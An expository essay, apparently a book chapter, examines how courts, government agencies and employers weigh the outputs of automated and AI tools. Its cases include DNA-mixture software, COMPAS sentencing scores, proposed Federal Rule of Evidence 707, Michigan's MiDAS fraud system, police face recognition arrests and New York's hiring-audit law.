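Some of the hardest disputes over machine evidence have been about programs that interpret mixtures of several people's DNA. Such a program estimates how much more likely the laboratory's data would be if the suspect had contributed to the mixture than if an unrelated person had. Before these programs, analysts often interpreted complex mixtures with methods that PCAST found too subjective and poorly specified. It considered the programs a promising improvement but wanted more testing by people other than their developers. A court that refused all such software could have been left with a worse method.

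In *State v. Pickett* (2021), New Jersey prosecutors relied on TrueAllele, a program made by Cybergenetics, to connect Corey Pickett to DNA from a gun and a ski mask after a fatal shooting. His lawyers wanted their experts to read the program's source code before the judge ruled on its reliability. Cybergenetics offered an inspection on strict terms, including $1 million in liability for breaking confidentiality. The appeals court ordered access under a protective order that kept the code secret from competitors. It reasoned that the defence needed an independent check, and noted that experts who examined similar programs had found faults.

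Other courts have decided differently. In *Commonwealth v. Foley* (2012), a Pennsylvania appeals court upheld TrueAllele evidence and reasoned that scientists could validate a program without seeing its code. In *People v. Chubbs* (2015), a California court cited *Foley* when it blocked an order to disclose the code. New York's highest court approved TrueAllele evidence without disclosure of the code in *People v. Wakefield* (2022) and rejected the argument that the defendant had a constitutional right to confront the code as if it were a witness.

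The court in *Foley* was right that researchers can measure a program's general error rate without its code, just as black-box studies measure the error rates of forensic examiners. But such tests can miss a fault that arises only in unusual cases. Horizon's faults affected only some branches, and Fujitsu's error log helped reveal them. So a defendant has good reason to ask for both test results and code, even though reading the code is a poor substitute for testing.

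### A secret score at sentencing

A Wisconsin court accepted a program whose workings neither the defendant nor the judge could examine. Prosecutors linked Eric Loomis to a drive-by shooting. He denied involvement but pleaded guilty to two lesser offences. Before sentencing, the judge received scores from the program, COMPAS, that rated Loomis a high risk of reoffending. The judge mentioned the scores when he sentenced Loomis to six years in prison. The company that made COMPAS treated the weight it gave each factor as a trade secret.

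In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the defendant argued that the use of a risk score at his sentencing denied him due process because he could not check whether the score was accurate. The Wisconsin Supreme Court answered that he could check the information that went into it, which came from his own answers and public records. Checking that information can show a defendant that a clerk entered the wrong number of convictions, but not whether the program gives those convictions too much weight or how often people rated high-risk do not reoffend.

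The court did not let judges use a score to decide whether someone goes to prison or for how long. It also required the report that contains the score to carry warnings:

- the company keeps its method secret
- the program compares defendants with a national sample, and nobody had completed a study checking it on Wisconsin's population
- some studies had raised concerns that it wrongly rates minority offenders as high-risk more often than others
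- the company must keep monitoring and updating the program as populations change
- its developers meant it for decisions about treatment and supervision, not for sentencing

The lack of a Wisconsin validation study is a gap in foundational validity, and the court responded by telling judges about it. At a trial, that gap might have been a reason to exclude the COMPAS score. But the usual rules of evidence don't apply at sentencing, so nobody had to show that COMPAS met the standard for expert testimony. In June 2017 the US Supreme Court declined to hear Loomis's appeal.

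### Proposed Rule 707

Jurors can also hear machine output from someone who knows nothing about the machine. Suppose a detective runs a blurred security image through a face recognition program and testifies that it named the defendant. If an expert had used the program to form an opinion, the prosecution would have to satisfy Rule 702. It is unclear whether the rule applies to the detective's testimony, even though jurors hear the same conclusion. In *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (2026), Jesse Furman, the federal judge who chairs the committee, gives a similar example of a witness who merely "pressed the button".

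The committee began studying AI in 2023 and drafted a new rule, 707, to close this gap. It preferred a new rule to another change in Rule 702, which it had just amended. Its parent body, the Standing Committee, approved the draft for public comment, which opened on August 15, 2025. The draft would have required "machine-generated evidence" offered without an expert to meet Rule 702's four conditions if a human witness giving the same opinion would have had to meet them. It exempted "simple scientific instruments".

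The committee held two hearings in January 2026 and received 59 written comments by the February deadline. Three supported the draft without reservation, 27 supported it with changes and 27 opposed it. Many people thought its wording was too broad. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a legal advocacy group, noted that a computer printout would count as machine-generated evidence under a dictionary definition of "machine". The group also argued in *WLF Counsels Rejection of Proposed New Federal Evidentiary Rule for AI* (2026) that the rule would probably encourage unreliable evidence. Other critics feared that it would invite parties to do without an expert. The Berkeley law professor Andrea Roth replied that "the status quo already allows this", as quoted in Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*.

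Another objection was that Rule 702 was written for people. One commenter, quoted in testimony published by the U.S. Courts, urged the committee to write standards for machines instead of making judges translate "the vocabulary of human expert witnesses". The committee's reporter, Daniel Capra, answered that the same AI result would then face different standards depending on whether an expert presented it.

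The sharpest disagreement was over whether the problem existed yet. The Justice Department said that AI evidence without an expert had not appeared in court and that judges already had enough power to deal with it. One witness in January said he or she had found no case in which a party had offered a generative AI system's conclusions without an expert. Nicole Owens, a federal public defender, said that her colleagues were already seeing such evidence. She distinguished a program that only copies a phone's contents, which may need no expert, from one that searches the copy for patterns and infers relationships. Both sides could be right, because a witness searching for generative AI would miss a case about older software, and a defender may see evidence in plea negotiations that never reaches a written ruling.

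On May 7, 2026, the committee revised the draft substantially.

| | Published draft, August 2025 | Revised draft, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Covers | "Machine-generated" evidence offered without an expert | AI evidence offered without an expert |
| Test | The four conditions of Rule 702, by cross-reference | The same four conditions, written out |
| Expert needed to establish reliability | Not stated | Ordinarily yes, with other proof allowed in exceptional circumstances |
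| Notice to the other side | None in the text | Required |
| Exemption | Simple scientific instruments | Facts a court may accept without proof, such as distances on Google Maps |

The committee's draft note advises judges to ask whether the training data represent the population in the case, whether anyone has validated the system in similar circumstances, and whether anyone independent of the developer has evaluated it. If nobody can explain how a system reached its result, the court should usually exclude that result unless validation studies show a low error rate and an expert can describe the system's training.

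These are much better questions than most judges asked about bite marks. But the draft may have its priorities backwards in ordinarily requiring an expert and treating proof by validation studies alone as exceptional. Good blind tests can measure a neural network's errors even if nobody can explain them, whereas an expert who can explain the network may not know how often it is wrong. The argument for requiring an expert is that lawyers can question her about whether the tests resemble the case at hand. Lawyers for Civil Justice's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee* raised the related problem that, under the draft, a party could use an expert to persuade the judge and then present the output to the jury with no expert to cross-examine.

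Requiring an expert could also hurt poor defendants. A defendant might have an accurate AI analysis of a video that supports his alibi but be unable to pay for an expert, while the prosecution's eyewitness can testify without a measured error rate. The exception for other proof could help him if good validation studies exist. Rule 707's effect would also depend on how strictly judges applied it. They have had Rule 702 for decades and have still rarely excluded the prosecution's forensic experts.

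The committee agreed that a draft this different would need a new round of public comment, and decided to consult technologists and practising lawyers first. So when the Standing Committee met on June 3 and 4, it had only a progress report on AI to consider, not a rule to approve.

*Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* (Brinsa, 2026) describes an opening panel on deepfakes, which are convincing fabrications made with AI, at the evidence committee's meeting in Boston on October 15, 2026. The committee has a separate draft for deepfakes, Rule 901(c), because Rule 707 concerns genuine AI output that may be wrong. Under Rule 901(c), a party challenging an item would have to present some evidence that it was fabricated, and the other side would then have to persuade the judge that it was more likely than not authentic.

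The future of Rule 707 is doubtful. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the AI project. Even if the draft moved forward, it could not take effect before December 2029, according to the Texas Law Review essay.

### Two other approaches

Jeffrey Bellin, a law professor at Vanderbilt, argues that American evidence law can mostly cope with AI, since experts must already show that the tools they rely on are reliable (abstract of a forthcoming article, reproduced in Solum 2026, *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem*). But no rule squarely prevents a witness who is not an expert, such as a victim or a police officer, from testifying that ChatGPT concluded that the defendant did it. If the officer said the same about a colleague's conclusion, it would usually be hearsay. Bellin would therefore extend the definition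 of hearsay to statements by AI.

Courts would still admit some of these statements, because the hearsay rule has many exceptions. The business records exception, for instance, might let in a bank's routine automated fraud alerts but not an answer that a detective got from a chatbot to prepare for trial. An advantage of this approach is that judges apply the hearsay rule every day. Furman's committee thought the rule fit poorly, because the remedy for hearsay is cross-examination and nobody can cross-examine an AI. Bellin could reply that the lack of cross-examination is a reason to keep the statement out unless there is other evidence that it is reliable.

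His proposal is strongest against casual use of a chatbot. It looks weaker against a bad tool that an institution uses every day, as the Post Office used Horizon, because regular use helps qualify the tool's output as a business record. The business records exception lets an opponent show that a record is untrustworthy, but a defendant would again need evidence of the fault. A hearsay rule for AI would therefore work better alongside a requirement for error rates than in place of one.

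*Ontario to formalize civil procedure rules on AI-generated evidence* (Wilbur, 2026) reports that, under the province's draft rules, a judge in a civil case could require a party to identify the AI system, its training data and the prompts, and to provide evidence that the system is valid and reliable. AI content that a party had not disclosed as such would be presumed inadmissible. Prompts matter because their wording can affect the answer. Peter Lauwers, the appeal judge who led the work, gives the example that asking an AI to compare an employee's productivity with that of colleagues may produce a different answer from asking about the employee's *lack* of productivity. Because prompts can reveal a lawyer's strategy, a party could refuse to disclose them, but the judge might then exclude the evidence. The draft had gone to the province's attorney general, and Lauwers expected the revised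 text in November 2026.

### Will AI follow bite marks?

The history of bite-mark evidence suggests two predictions about AI. Courts will cite early decisions admitting an AI product's output as precedent for admitting it later, even after the company has changed the software but kept the name. Judges who doubt a product will also admit its output anyway and leave the jury to weigh those doubts.

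The DNA programs partly support the first prediction, since the court in *Chubbs* drew on *Foley* in a dispute over the same product. It is harder to document a court approving a substantially changed AI system because another court had accepted an earlier version. Fraser found the original version of Horizon unreliable, its replacement in 2010 only slightly better, and the version in use by 2019 far more robust. A ruling on any one of them would have been a poor guide to the others, though all three were called Horizon. The same problem could arise with AI products, many of which companies now update several times a year.

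There is better evidence that courts leave doubts to the jury, although much of it concerns human experts, as in the rulings that prompted the 2023 amendment to Rule 702. Furman also records a recent case in which a man accused of sexual assault said that a video of the crime was a deepfake, and the court held that his claim affected the weight of the evidence, not its admissibility. That may have been right if he offered nothing to support the claim. *Loomis* follows a similar pattern at sentencing, where the judge, rather than a jury, weighs the doubts and is given a list of warnings instead of proof.

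Some recent rulings count against both predictions. In *State v. Puloka* (2024), a Washington state judge refused to let a murder defendant show jurors a phone video that AI software had sharpened, because forensic video analysts did not accept the method. In *Matter of Weber* (2024), a New York case, an expert had used Microsoft's Copilot, a chatbot, to check his calculation of a trust's losses, but could not remember what he had asked it. The judge put a similar question to Copilot on several court computers and got slightly different answers. The judge ruled that parties must disclose AI-generated evidence and that a court should hold a hearing on its reliability before admitting it.

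A judge could not have tested a forensic dentist so easily. But prosecutors did not offer the evidence in either *Puloka* or *Weber*. In *Puloka* the defence offered it, and *Weber* was a civil case about a trust. Bite-mark evidence lasted in criminal trials because judges would not exclude it when prosecutors offered it. *Pickett* did go against the prosecution, but it only gave the defence a chance to examine the software.

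## How agencies treat AI judgments

A prosecutor has to persuade a court before a machine's output can help convict anyone. Based on such output, an agency can often stop someone's benefits, refuse a grant or make an arrest, and leave the person to object afterwards.

### Why agencies defer

Agencies usually have more cases than their staff can examine, so officials who question a computer's answers fall behind those who accept them. Some agencies also have targets to meet. In 2025 the Trump administration wanted to raise deportations to a million a year, according to NPR (2025), and tools that identify people quickly would help it reach that number.

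Officials can also expect more blame for missing a threat than for making a false accusation. An auditor or a newspaper may discover that they cleared a spy or paid a fraudster, but often nobody else learns that they accused an innocent person. Suppose an official expects *M* units of blame for a missed threat and *F* for a false accusation, and a tool's flag has a probability *p* of being right. Acting on the flag brings (1 − *p*)*F* units of blame on average, and ignoring it brings *pM*, so acting is safer for the official whenever *p* is greater than *F*/(*F* + *M*). If a missed threat brings 19 times as much blame as a false accusation, the threshold is 5 percent, and the official will act on flags even knowing that they are wrong nearly 19 times out of 20.

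A low threshold makes sense when a missed threat is much worse than a false alarm, as with a bomb on a plane. But officials weigh the harm to an innocent person only if somebody holds them responsible for it. The evidence that agencies seldom hold them responsible is anecdotal. *She fumbled child-sex sting, but isn't on list of unreliable cops* (Webster-Bass, 2026) describes a Florida deputy who wrongfully arrested an innocent man and was not put on the list of unreliable officers.

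The burden of proof often shifts too. A prosecutor must prove guilt, but someone an agency has flagged may have to prove the flag wrong, by a deadline and without knowing how the tool works.

### Michigan's fraud computer

In October 2013 Michigan's unemployment agency began letting a computer system called MiDAS decide whether people had claimed benefits dishonestly. MiDAS applied rules that people had written and did not use machine learning, but a modern AI system could feed its results into the same process of notices, deadlines and penalties.

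The process began with records from claimants and employers. Suppose a woman earned $650 a week for eight weeks, lost her job, and truthfully claimed benefits for the remaining five weeks of the quarter. Her employer reported $5,200 for the whole quarter. The agency averaged such totals over all 13 weeks, so she appeared to have earned $400 in each week for which she had reported nothing.

The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency (2023) explained that MiDAS could stop payment and send the claimant a questionnaire when records conflicted. Someone accused of fraud could appeal to an administrative law judge, but only within a time limit. According to OPEN MINDS's *Michigan’s Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017), the state auditor found that the agency had failed to notify accused people properly in 2014, so they could not appeal in time.

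Government Technology reports that the agency charged penalties of four times the disputed benefits, and that the state garnished people's wages and seized their tax refunds. Some people also faced criminal charges. Until August 7, 2015, MiDAS could make fraud findings without human review, including in cases that went back to 2007.

MiDAS flagged 53,633 cases as fraud in under two years. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reports that the state re-examined some of them and found that the system had been wrong 93 percent of the time. In August 2017, the agency finished a larger review of 62,784 cases, involving 49,910 people, in which it had imposed a penalty and the person had not appealed. The results below come from MIRS News Service (2017) and WKAR's *Michigan Reverses 70 Percent of Fraud Cases, To Refund $21M* (2017), with the middle row calculated by subtraction.

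| Who made the finding | Cases | Reversed | Share reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiDAS alone | 40,195 | about 34,200 | 85% |
| Staff had some part | 22,589 | about 9,800 | about 43% |
| Total | 62,784 | about 44,000 | 70% |

If every finding that was not overturned was correct, MiDAS had a positive predictive value of about 15 percent when it operated alone. Nobody can calculate its false positive rate from these figures because they don't include the honest claimants it did not flag.

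A reversal did not always mean that the claimant had been honest. If an accusation depended on averaged wages, the agency reversed it unless the employer supplied weekly figures, and employers often didn't. Without those figures, the agency had no good evidence that the claimant had cheated.

Staff did better than the computer but still got a great many cases wrong, partly because they had used the same averages. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (May 2017) gave interim results for cases involving staff, in which averaging had led to 72 percent of the reversals. The US Department of Labor had disallowed averaging by then.

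The agency had early warnings. In April 2014 a judge, Winston Wheaton, wrote that one fraud finding "resulted from a glitch in the agency's new MiDAS system". The computer went on deciding cases alone for another 15 months. FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016) reports that the backlog of appeals passed 26,000 in April 2015. Judges upheld only 8 percent of the fraud findings that people appealed, and a later review of people who had not appealed had nearly as bad a result. Until that review, an official could have explained the 8 percent by saying that innocent people are more likely to appeal, and could have taken the other people's silence as agreement. ShotSpotter's maker similarly counted an alert as correct if no police department challenged it.

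The agency took almost two years to stop the automatic findings. It finished reviewing them two years later and announced $20.8 million in refunds. Accused people were still suing officials and contractors when the federal appeals court for the Sixth Circuit ruled in *Cahoo v. SAS Institute Inc* (2023). That December, the agency was still waiting to replace the computer system. The news release that mentioned this, the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *UIA says latest audit addresses pandemic-era issues* (2023), opened with the number of people charged with fraud, the number of convictions and the amount of money recovered.

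### From a list of faces to an arrest

Police face recognition uses machine learning. An officer uploads a picture of an unknown person, often a frame from a security camera. The software converts the face into numbers, compares them with those of stored photographs, and lists the most similar faces with a score for each. A Detroit police employee testified that a search could return up to 500 candidates, according to the *Amicus Curiae Brief of the American Civil Liberties Union* (2026), filed in an Ohio case.

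At most one person on the list is the culprit, and if the culprit's photograph isn't in the database, everyone on the list is innocent. A score of 93 percent measures how similar the software finds two images, not the chance that they show the same person. A large database makes lookalikes more likely. Florida's police system held 38.5 million images in 2022. If each image showed a different person and the software rated one stranger in a million as a close match, a search would find about 38 innocent people.

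Someone then chooses a candidate. Research cited in the ACLU's brief found that people make mistakes about half the time when they judge which faces on such lists match. Police may then show a witness a line-up containing the candidate's photograph and several "fillers", people they know to be innocent. The police choose fillers who resemble the candidate, but the software listed the candidate for resembling the culprit, so an innocent candidate will usually look more like the culprit than the fillers do.

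Suppose witnesses pick a guilty suspect 60 percent of the time. If police found an innocent suspect through an unrelated clue, witnesses might pick him only 10 percent of the time, giving a Bayes factor of 6 (0.60 / 0.10). If the software found him because he looks like the culprit, witnesses might pick him 50 percent of the time. The Bayes factor then falls to 1.2 (0.60 / 0.50), so a witness's pick adds almost no evidence of guilt, even though the police file appears to contain two identifications.

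Robert Dillon, a crabber from Fort Myers, Florida, is suing over an arrest of this kind. In November 2023 a man tried to lure a child out of a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach, more than 300 miles from Dillon's home. According to the ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2026), face recognition listed Dillon as a possible match, and police showed a line-up to a witness who had not seen the crime. The complaint alleges that the investigator deliberately left out of his warrant application a licence-plate search indicating that Dillon's vehicles had not been in the area. Prosecutors eventually dropped the charges. The investigator was promoted four months after the arrest.

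The police department's written policy called face recognition results "strictly investigative leads". But the complaint says the policy did not specify what other evidence an officer needed before seeking a warrant.

Officers may not know that a lead came from face recognition. Yu and Wessler, who work for the ACLU, describe an example in *More than a dozen wrongful arrests due to police reliance*. After someone made fraudulent withdrawals from bank branches in Maryland, an investigator for the bank emailed a picture of the suspect to a national list of police and private investigators. A recipient ran it through face recognition and replied with the name of Kimberlee Williams, a grandmother in Oklahoma, who later spent six months in jail. The bank told police in one county that software had identified her, without saying who ran the search. It told police in two other counties only that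 the suspect had been "recognized" as a suspect in the first county's investigation.

In the Ohio case, a detective told a judge that police had "received an identification" from an intelligence-sharing centre, but did not mention face recognition. The trial court excluded the resulting evidence, and the state appealed. In both cases, officials gave an uncertain match more procedural authority as it passed between offices.

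Yu and Wessler counted 14 wrongful arrests in the United States by April 2026, and the Dillon complaint listed 15 in July. Payne (2026), in *How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom*, reported another from Jacksonville in September. The arrest of Alain Vizcay Osorio, whose case reached a federal judge in Kentucky that autumn, is on neither ACLU list and brings the total to at least 17.

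The true number is probably higher, since defendants often don't know that police used the software. A Washington Post investigation, summarised by the AI Incident Database, found that Miami police ran 2,500 searches between 2020 and 2024, leading to at least 186 arrests and 50 convictions. Fewer than 7 percent of defendants learned about the technology. The known victims also tend to have strong alibis. According to Common Dreams, the Jacksonville sheriff's office accused Jalil Richardson of stealing a vehicle, but his time sheets showed that he was at work in North Carolina. A man who was home alone near the crime would find it much harder to clear his name.

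### Detroit's rules and the police defence

Detroit police arrested Robert Williams for shoplifting in January 2020 after a false facial recognition match and a line-up. The city settled his lawsuit for $300,000 in June 2024 (White, *Facial recognition technology incorrectly flagged a man as a shoplifting suspect*, 2024). It admitted no liability (ACLU, *Final Order of Dismissal and Settlement Agreement*, 2024) but agreed to change its rules.

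Detroit police may no longer arrest someone on a facial recognition match alone, or on a match followed directly by a line-up. Before holding a line-up, they must have independent and reliable evidence connecting the person to the crime. The ACLU's *Civil Rights Advocates Achieve the Nation’s Strongest Police Department Policy* adds that the city must train officers in the technology's risks and audit every case since 2017 in which police used it to obtain an arrest warrant. The audit may find mistakes that no defendant knew to complain about. A court can enforce the agreement for four years.

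Elsewhere the law is less settled. In August 2025 a federal judge dismissed a suit by Porcha Woodruff, whom Detroit police had arrested for carjacking when she was eight months pregnant. Insurance Journal (2025) reports that the victim had picked her from a line-up, and that the judge found the officer was not immediately aware of evidence that would have cleared her. In November 2026 the judge in Osorio's case, S. Chad Meredith, ruled that the Constitution forbids an arrest based on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI", according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026). He also refused to give the detective, who denies wrongdoing, immunity at that stage. Meredith's ruling might not protect someone like Woodruff if courts accept a line-up as corroboration.

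Police defend face recognition as a source of leads. The Jacksonville sheriff's office called it "just one tool in a large toolbox". That is a reasonable defence of the software, since detectives also follow anonymous tips that often turn out to be wrong, and Miami obtained convictions after using face recognition. The algorithms have also improved, and Biometric Update's *Wrongful arrest based on false FRT match sparks lawsuit from Florida man* notes that the best ones now show very small differences in accuracy between demographic groups. But a better algorithm cannot make a line-up independent of the search that produced it. The remaining false matches may even be more convincing, because the people wrongly matched look more like the culprit.

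### Mobile Fortify

US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) has put a similar search on its officers' phones. An officer can use the app, Mobile Fortify, to photograph a face and compare it with 200 million stored images. 404 Media's *Inside ICE’s Supercharged Facial Recognition App of 200 Million Images* reports that the app can then show the person's name, nationality and any deportation order.

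Most police policies treat a match as a lead, but ICE officials have reportedly given it much more weight. Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House Homeland Security Committee, said ICE officials had told lawmakers that an apparent match was a "definitive" determination of a person's status. By his account, quoted by Common Dreams, an officer could ignore a person's birth certificate if the app indicated that the person was not a citizen.

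A conflict between a birth certificate and ICE's facial recognition app is a reason to investigate further, because either could mislead an officer. The certificate has no photograph and could belong to someone else, and the app can misidentify people. According to an official's testimony obtained by 404 Media for *ICE's Facial Recognition App Misidentified a Woman. Twice*, the app returned two different names for a woman detained in Oregon in 2025, and both were wrong. Because the names differed, officers could tell that at least one was false even without knowing who she was. They would have had no such warning if they had stopped after the first.

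In 2025, a group of senators asked ICE to stop using the app. In June 2026, NPR's *Some local police have access to an ICE facial recognition app* reported that the government had planned a similar app for local police who make immigration arrests. A Homeland Security document gives its launch date as September 2025. The new app searches more than 250 million records, then either tells the officer not to detain the person or provides a code for getting more information from ICE. The government keeps each photograph for 15 years. Officers in a programme that includes about 1,300 police agencies would probably use the app.

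Clare Garvie, a policing researcher at New York University, told NPR that it was unclear whether officers needed any suspicion before scanning someone. The answer affects how often a match will be right. Suppose an app correctly flags 95 percent of deportable people and wrongly flags 1 in 200 others. If officers scan 10,000 people and half are deportable, about 25 of the 4,775 flags will be wrong. If they scan 10,000 passers-by and only 1 in 100 is deportable, about 50 of 145 flags will be wrong. Homeland Security says its methods are constitutional and respect privacy, but it declined to tell NPR more about how police use the app. In its own document, the department accepts that officers may photograph US citizens.

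### Vetting academics

The Pentagon plans to use automated tools to check the researchers it funds for undisclosed ties to rival countries, chiefly China. A federal watchdog had found that two overseers were not enough to vet 27,000 research awards, Marine Corps Times reports. They would have about nine minutes per award if they reviewed each one once a year. Under a January 2026 directive, the department's AI office is to find tools for "automated vetting and continuous monitoring". The Pentagon also wants software to score polygraph charts.

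Automation could make human review more thorough here. If software flagged 5 percent of the awards, the two overseers would have about three hours for each flagged case. They would still see none of the other 25,650 unless they also checked a sample. Much of the information may also be missing. The inspector general found that about 80 percent of sampled Air Force transactions lacked documents that can reveal problematic relationships. Software can quickly list the missing forms, but it can't determine what a researcher would have written on them.

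An AI-aided report by Republicans on a House committee wrongly named a Chinese state laboratory as the sponsor of nine essays. The laboratory had supported only one, which had no American authors or federal money. The report also treated a paper as Pentagon-funded because it cited work that the US military had funded. Toby Smith of the Association of American Universities argues that people made similar mistakes during the China Initiative, a federal programme that charged dozens of scientists and later dropped most of the cases. Investigators sometimes took co-authorship as a sign of close contact, or an old affiliation as a current one. An AI system that uses the same indicators could repeat those mistakes much faster.

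The Pentagon says its tools will "augment human expertise". David Cattler, who led its vetting agency until September 2025, likewise wants people to judge context and intent, but he thinks automation is needed to handle the number of researchers and duplicate alerts. The department does not disclose how it weighs different signs of risk. This secrecy may stop a spy from evading the checks, but a researcher who loses funding because of an old affiliation won't know what to correct.

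### Which mechanisms recur

All these agencies have a reason to value a tool for its speed, regardless of its accuracy. Errors also stay hidden when people miss an appeal deadline or never learn that software picked them out. A human check can add little, as when Michigan's staff averaged wages or a witness picked the lookalike that software had chosen. Court precedent has mattered less than it did for bite marks, because an agency can often act before a court hears the case.

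Michigan came closest to testing a tool and dropping it, but in the wrong order. It ended the automatic findings in August 2015 while keeping the computer system, and only later reviews showed how often those findings had been wrong. Checking ten findings at the start could have warned the agency. If 85 percent of findings are wrong, the chance that ten chosen at random are all correct is 0.15¹⁰, or about 1 in 170 million. But the checker would have needed to ask employers for weekly wages, because someone who used the quarterly average again could have approved all ten.

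## How firms and universities treat AI judgments

A private employer can buy screening software and use it to reject applicants without a judge first deciding whether it is reliable. In the United States, a rejected applicant usually has no right to an explanation. But lenders must give reasons for refusing credit, and Congress has restricted employers' use of the polygraph since 1988. Public universities must give a student accused of misconduct some kind of fair hearing, while private universities mostly have to provide only the process set out in their own rules.

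A firm faces more pressure than a government agency from customers, who can leave, and from people it has harmed, who can sue for damages. But either pressure works only if the loss from a mistake falls on whoever made it.

### Which mistakes a firm notices

A bank that lends to someone who defaults loses money and can trace the loss to a credit score. If it turns away someone who would have repaid, it loses the profit on that loan and never finds out. Similarly, employers soon discover a bad hire, but a good applicant whom the software ranked low goes elsewhere.

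An employer could look for low-scoring applicants worth hiring by interviewing a random sample of low scorers without telling the interviewers the scores. If 10 of 50 were worth hiring, roughly 200 of every 1,000 low scorers probably were too. These interviews take staff time, which the employer bought the software to save.

Lawsuits can make hidden mistakes expensive for an employer, but a lawsuit by one person rarely does. Suppose a tool saves an employer $200,000 a year and unlawfully screens out 1,000 people, each of whom could win $50,000. If only one of them sues, the employer pays $50,000 and still comes out ahead, although the tool has done $50 million of harm. If all 1,000 can sue together, the employer could have to pay the full $50 million.

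### Edelman's theory of compliance

An employer that fears such a suit will want to show it took precautions. The sociologist Lauren Edelman argued that courts come to accept such precautions as proof that the employer obeyed the law. She called this legal endogeneity, because the law's meaning comes partly from the organisations it regulates.

The Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids discrimination at work but is vague about what employers must do to comply. Employers respond by creating grievance procedures, evaluation forms and anti-harassment policies. Lawyers and personnel managers recommend these to other firms as protection against lawsuits, until they become standard. Employers then cite them in court. Judges at first mention the procedures, later treat them as relevant, and finally infer from their existence that the employer did not discriminate.

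Edelman and her colleagues tested the theory on 1,024 federal employment discrimination opinions from 1965 to 1999. In *When Organizations Rule* they report that judges increasingly deferred to such procedures. But written opinions leave out the many cases that settle, and some of the procedures may have deserved the deference. *Political Economy and Working Law* (2019), an essay on Edelman's book, points out that this managerial style of compliance isn't always harmful. Talking About Organizations' *Organizations and Law* notes that courts can also find an employer liable despite its paperwork. The theory therefore describes a tendency, and each case has to be checked for whether the judge asked if the procedure worked.

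The law professor Kimberly Krawiec, quoted by Chicago Reference, picks out three conditions that Edelman thought encourage symbolic compliance: ambiguous law, no clear measure of outcomes, and intermediaries who interpret the law for firms. All three mostly hold for hiring software.

### New York's bias audits

New York City's Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, requires employers that use automated hiring tools to commission an independent bias audit every year, publish the results and notify applicants. The audit's main figure is the impact ratio, a group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. If a tool selects 200 of 1,000 men and 150 of 1,000 women, the ratio for women is 0.15 / 0.20, or 0.75. Under a common rule of thumb, a ratio below 0.80 is a warning sign, but the law sets no minimum ratio.

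An impact ratio doesn't measure whether the tool picks good workers. Software that chose applicants by lottery would score close to 1 for every group. The law also requires figures only for race and sex, so an employer can comply fully without learning how its tool treats older or disabled applicants.

When a hiring tool scores applicants, auditors compare the share of each group that scores above the median. Filippi, Zannone and colleagues, who work for a company that sells such audits, argue in *Local Law 144* (2023) that this measure cannot reliably detect bias. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median. The impact ratio, which is one group's share divided by the other's, is then 1, indicating no disparity. But if men hold the 20 highest scores and the employer interviews only those 20 applicants, no woman gets an interview.

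Few employers have published an audit. For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. The other 373 employers did not necessarily break the law, because some may not use automated tools, and employers decide for themselves whether the law covers the tools they do use. An employer with an embarrassing ratio therefore has a reason to conclude that it is exempt, so the published audits probably look better than the unpublished ones would. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues tried to collect every public report for *Auditing the Audits* (2025) and had found only 44 by November 2024.

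New York City seldom challenged anyone's decision under its AI hiring law, Local Law 144. In December 2025 the state comptroller called the city's enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). City officials had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible violations among the same companies (AI Audits USA's *Local Law 144 statistics*). The city has agreed to most of the comptroller's recommendations.

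This fits the early steps of Edelman's theory. A vague duty has produced a standard document and a small industry to supply it. In her last step, judges would treat a published audit as proof that an employer did not discriminate. So far, the court in the leading American case on hiring software has not done this.

### *Mobley v. Workday*

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's software and got none of them. He once applied at 12:55 a.m. and received a rejection less than an hour later. In February 2023, he sued Workday rather than the employers.

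Workday answered that it only sells software and that its customers decide whom to hire. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin ruled that anti-discrimination law can cover a vendor as an employer's "agent" if the employer has handed it part of its hiring work. Her *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024) uses the hypothetical example of a vendor that secretly builds a tool to screen out graduates of historically Black colleges. Employers who use the tool unknowingly have not discriminated intentionally, so nobody would be liable if the law did not reach the vendor. She dismissed the claim that Workday meant to discriminate but let Mobley argue disparate impact, meaning that a neutral-looking practice disproportionately shuts out a protected group.

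In May 2025 Lin provisionally let applicants aged 40 and over join the age claim, and more than 15,000 have. In March 2026 she confirmed that the federal age law protects job applicants from disparate impact (HR Dive, 2026), and in June she let claims under California law go ahead.

The applicants have had more trouble getting evidence. Workday tells the public in an "AI Fact Sheet" that it tests for bias, so the applicants asked for the results. A magistrate judge denied the request in May 2026 because Workday's lawyers had selected the test data to give legal advice (Maatman, Brown and Underwood, in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*). The applicants also wanted records of who had applied for jobs. The judge found that those records belong to Workday's customers and that Workday did not control them, although some of the customers had said the applicants should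 ask Workday.

The ruling on bias tests supports Edelman's theory but also limits it. Workday can reassure customers by mentioning tests whose results applicants cannot see. But it was able to keep the results secret partly because it had not argued in court that its tools were unbiased. Houston Harbaugh's *The Black Box Stays Partially Closed*, a newsletter for defence lawyers, warns that a company that uses favourable tests as a defence may have to hand over the data. It also advises companies to have lawyers design their bias tests from the start, which would leave outsiders with even less to check.

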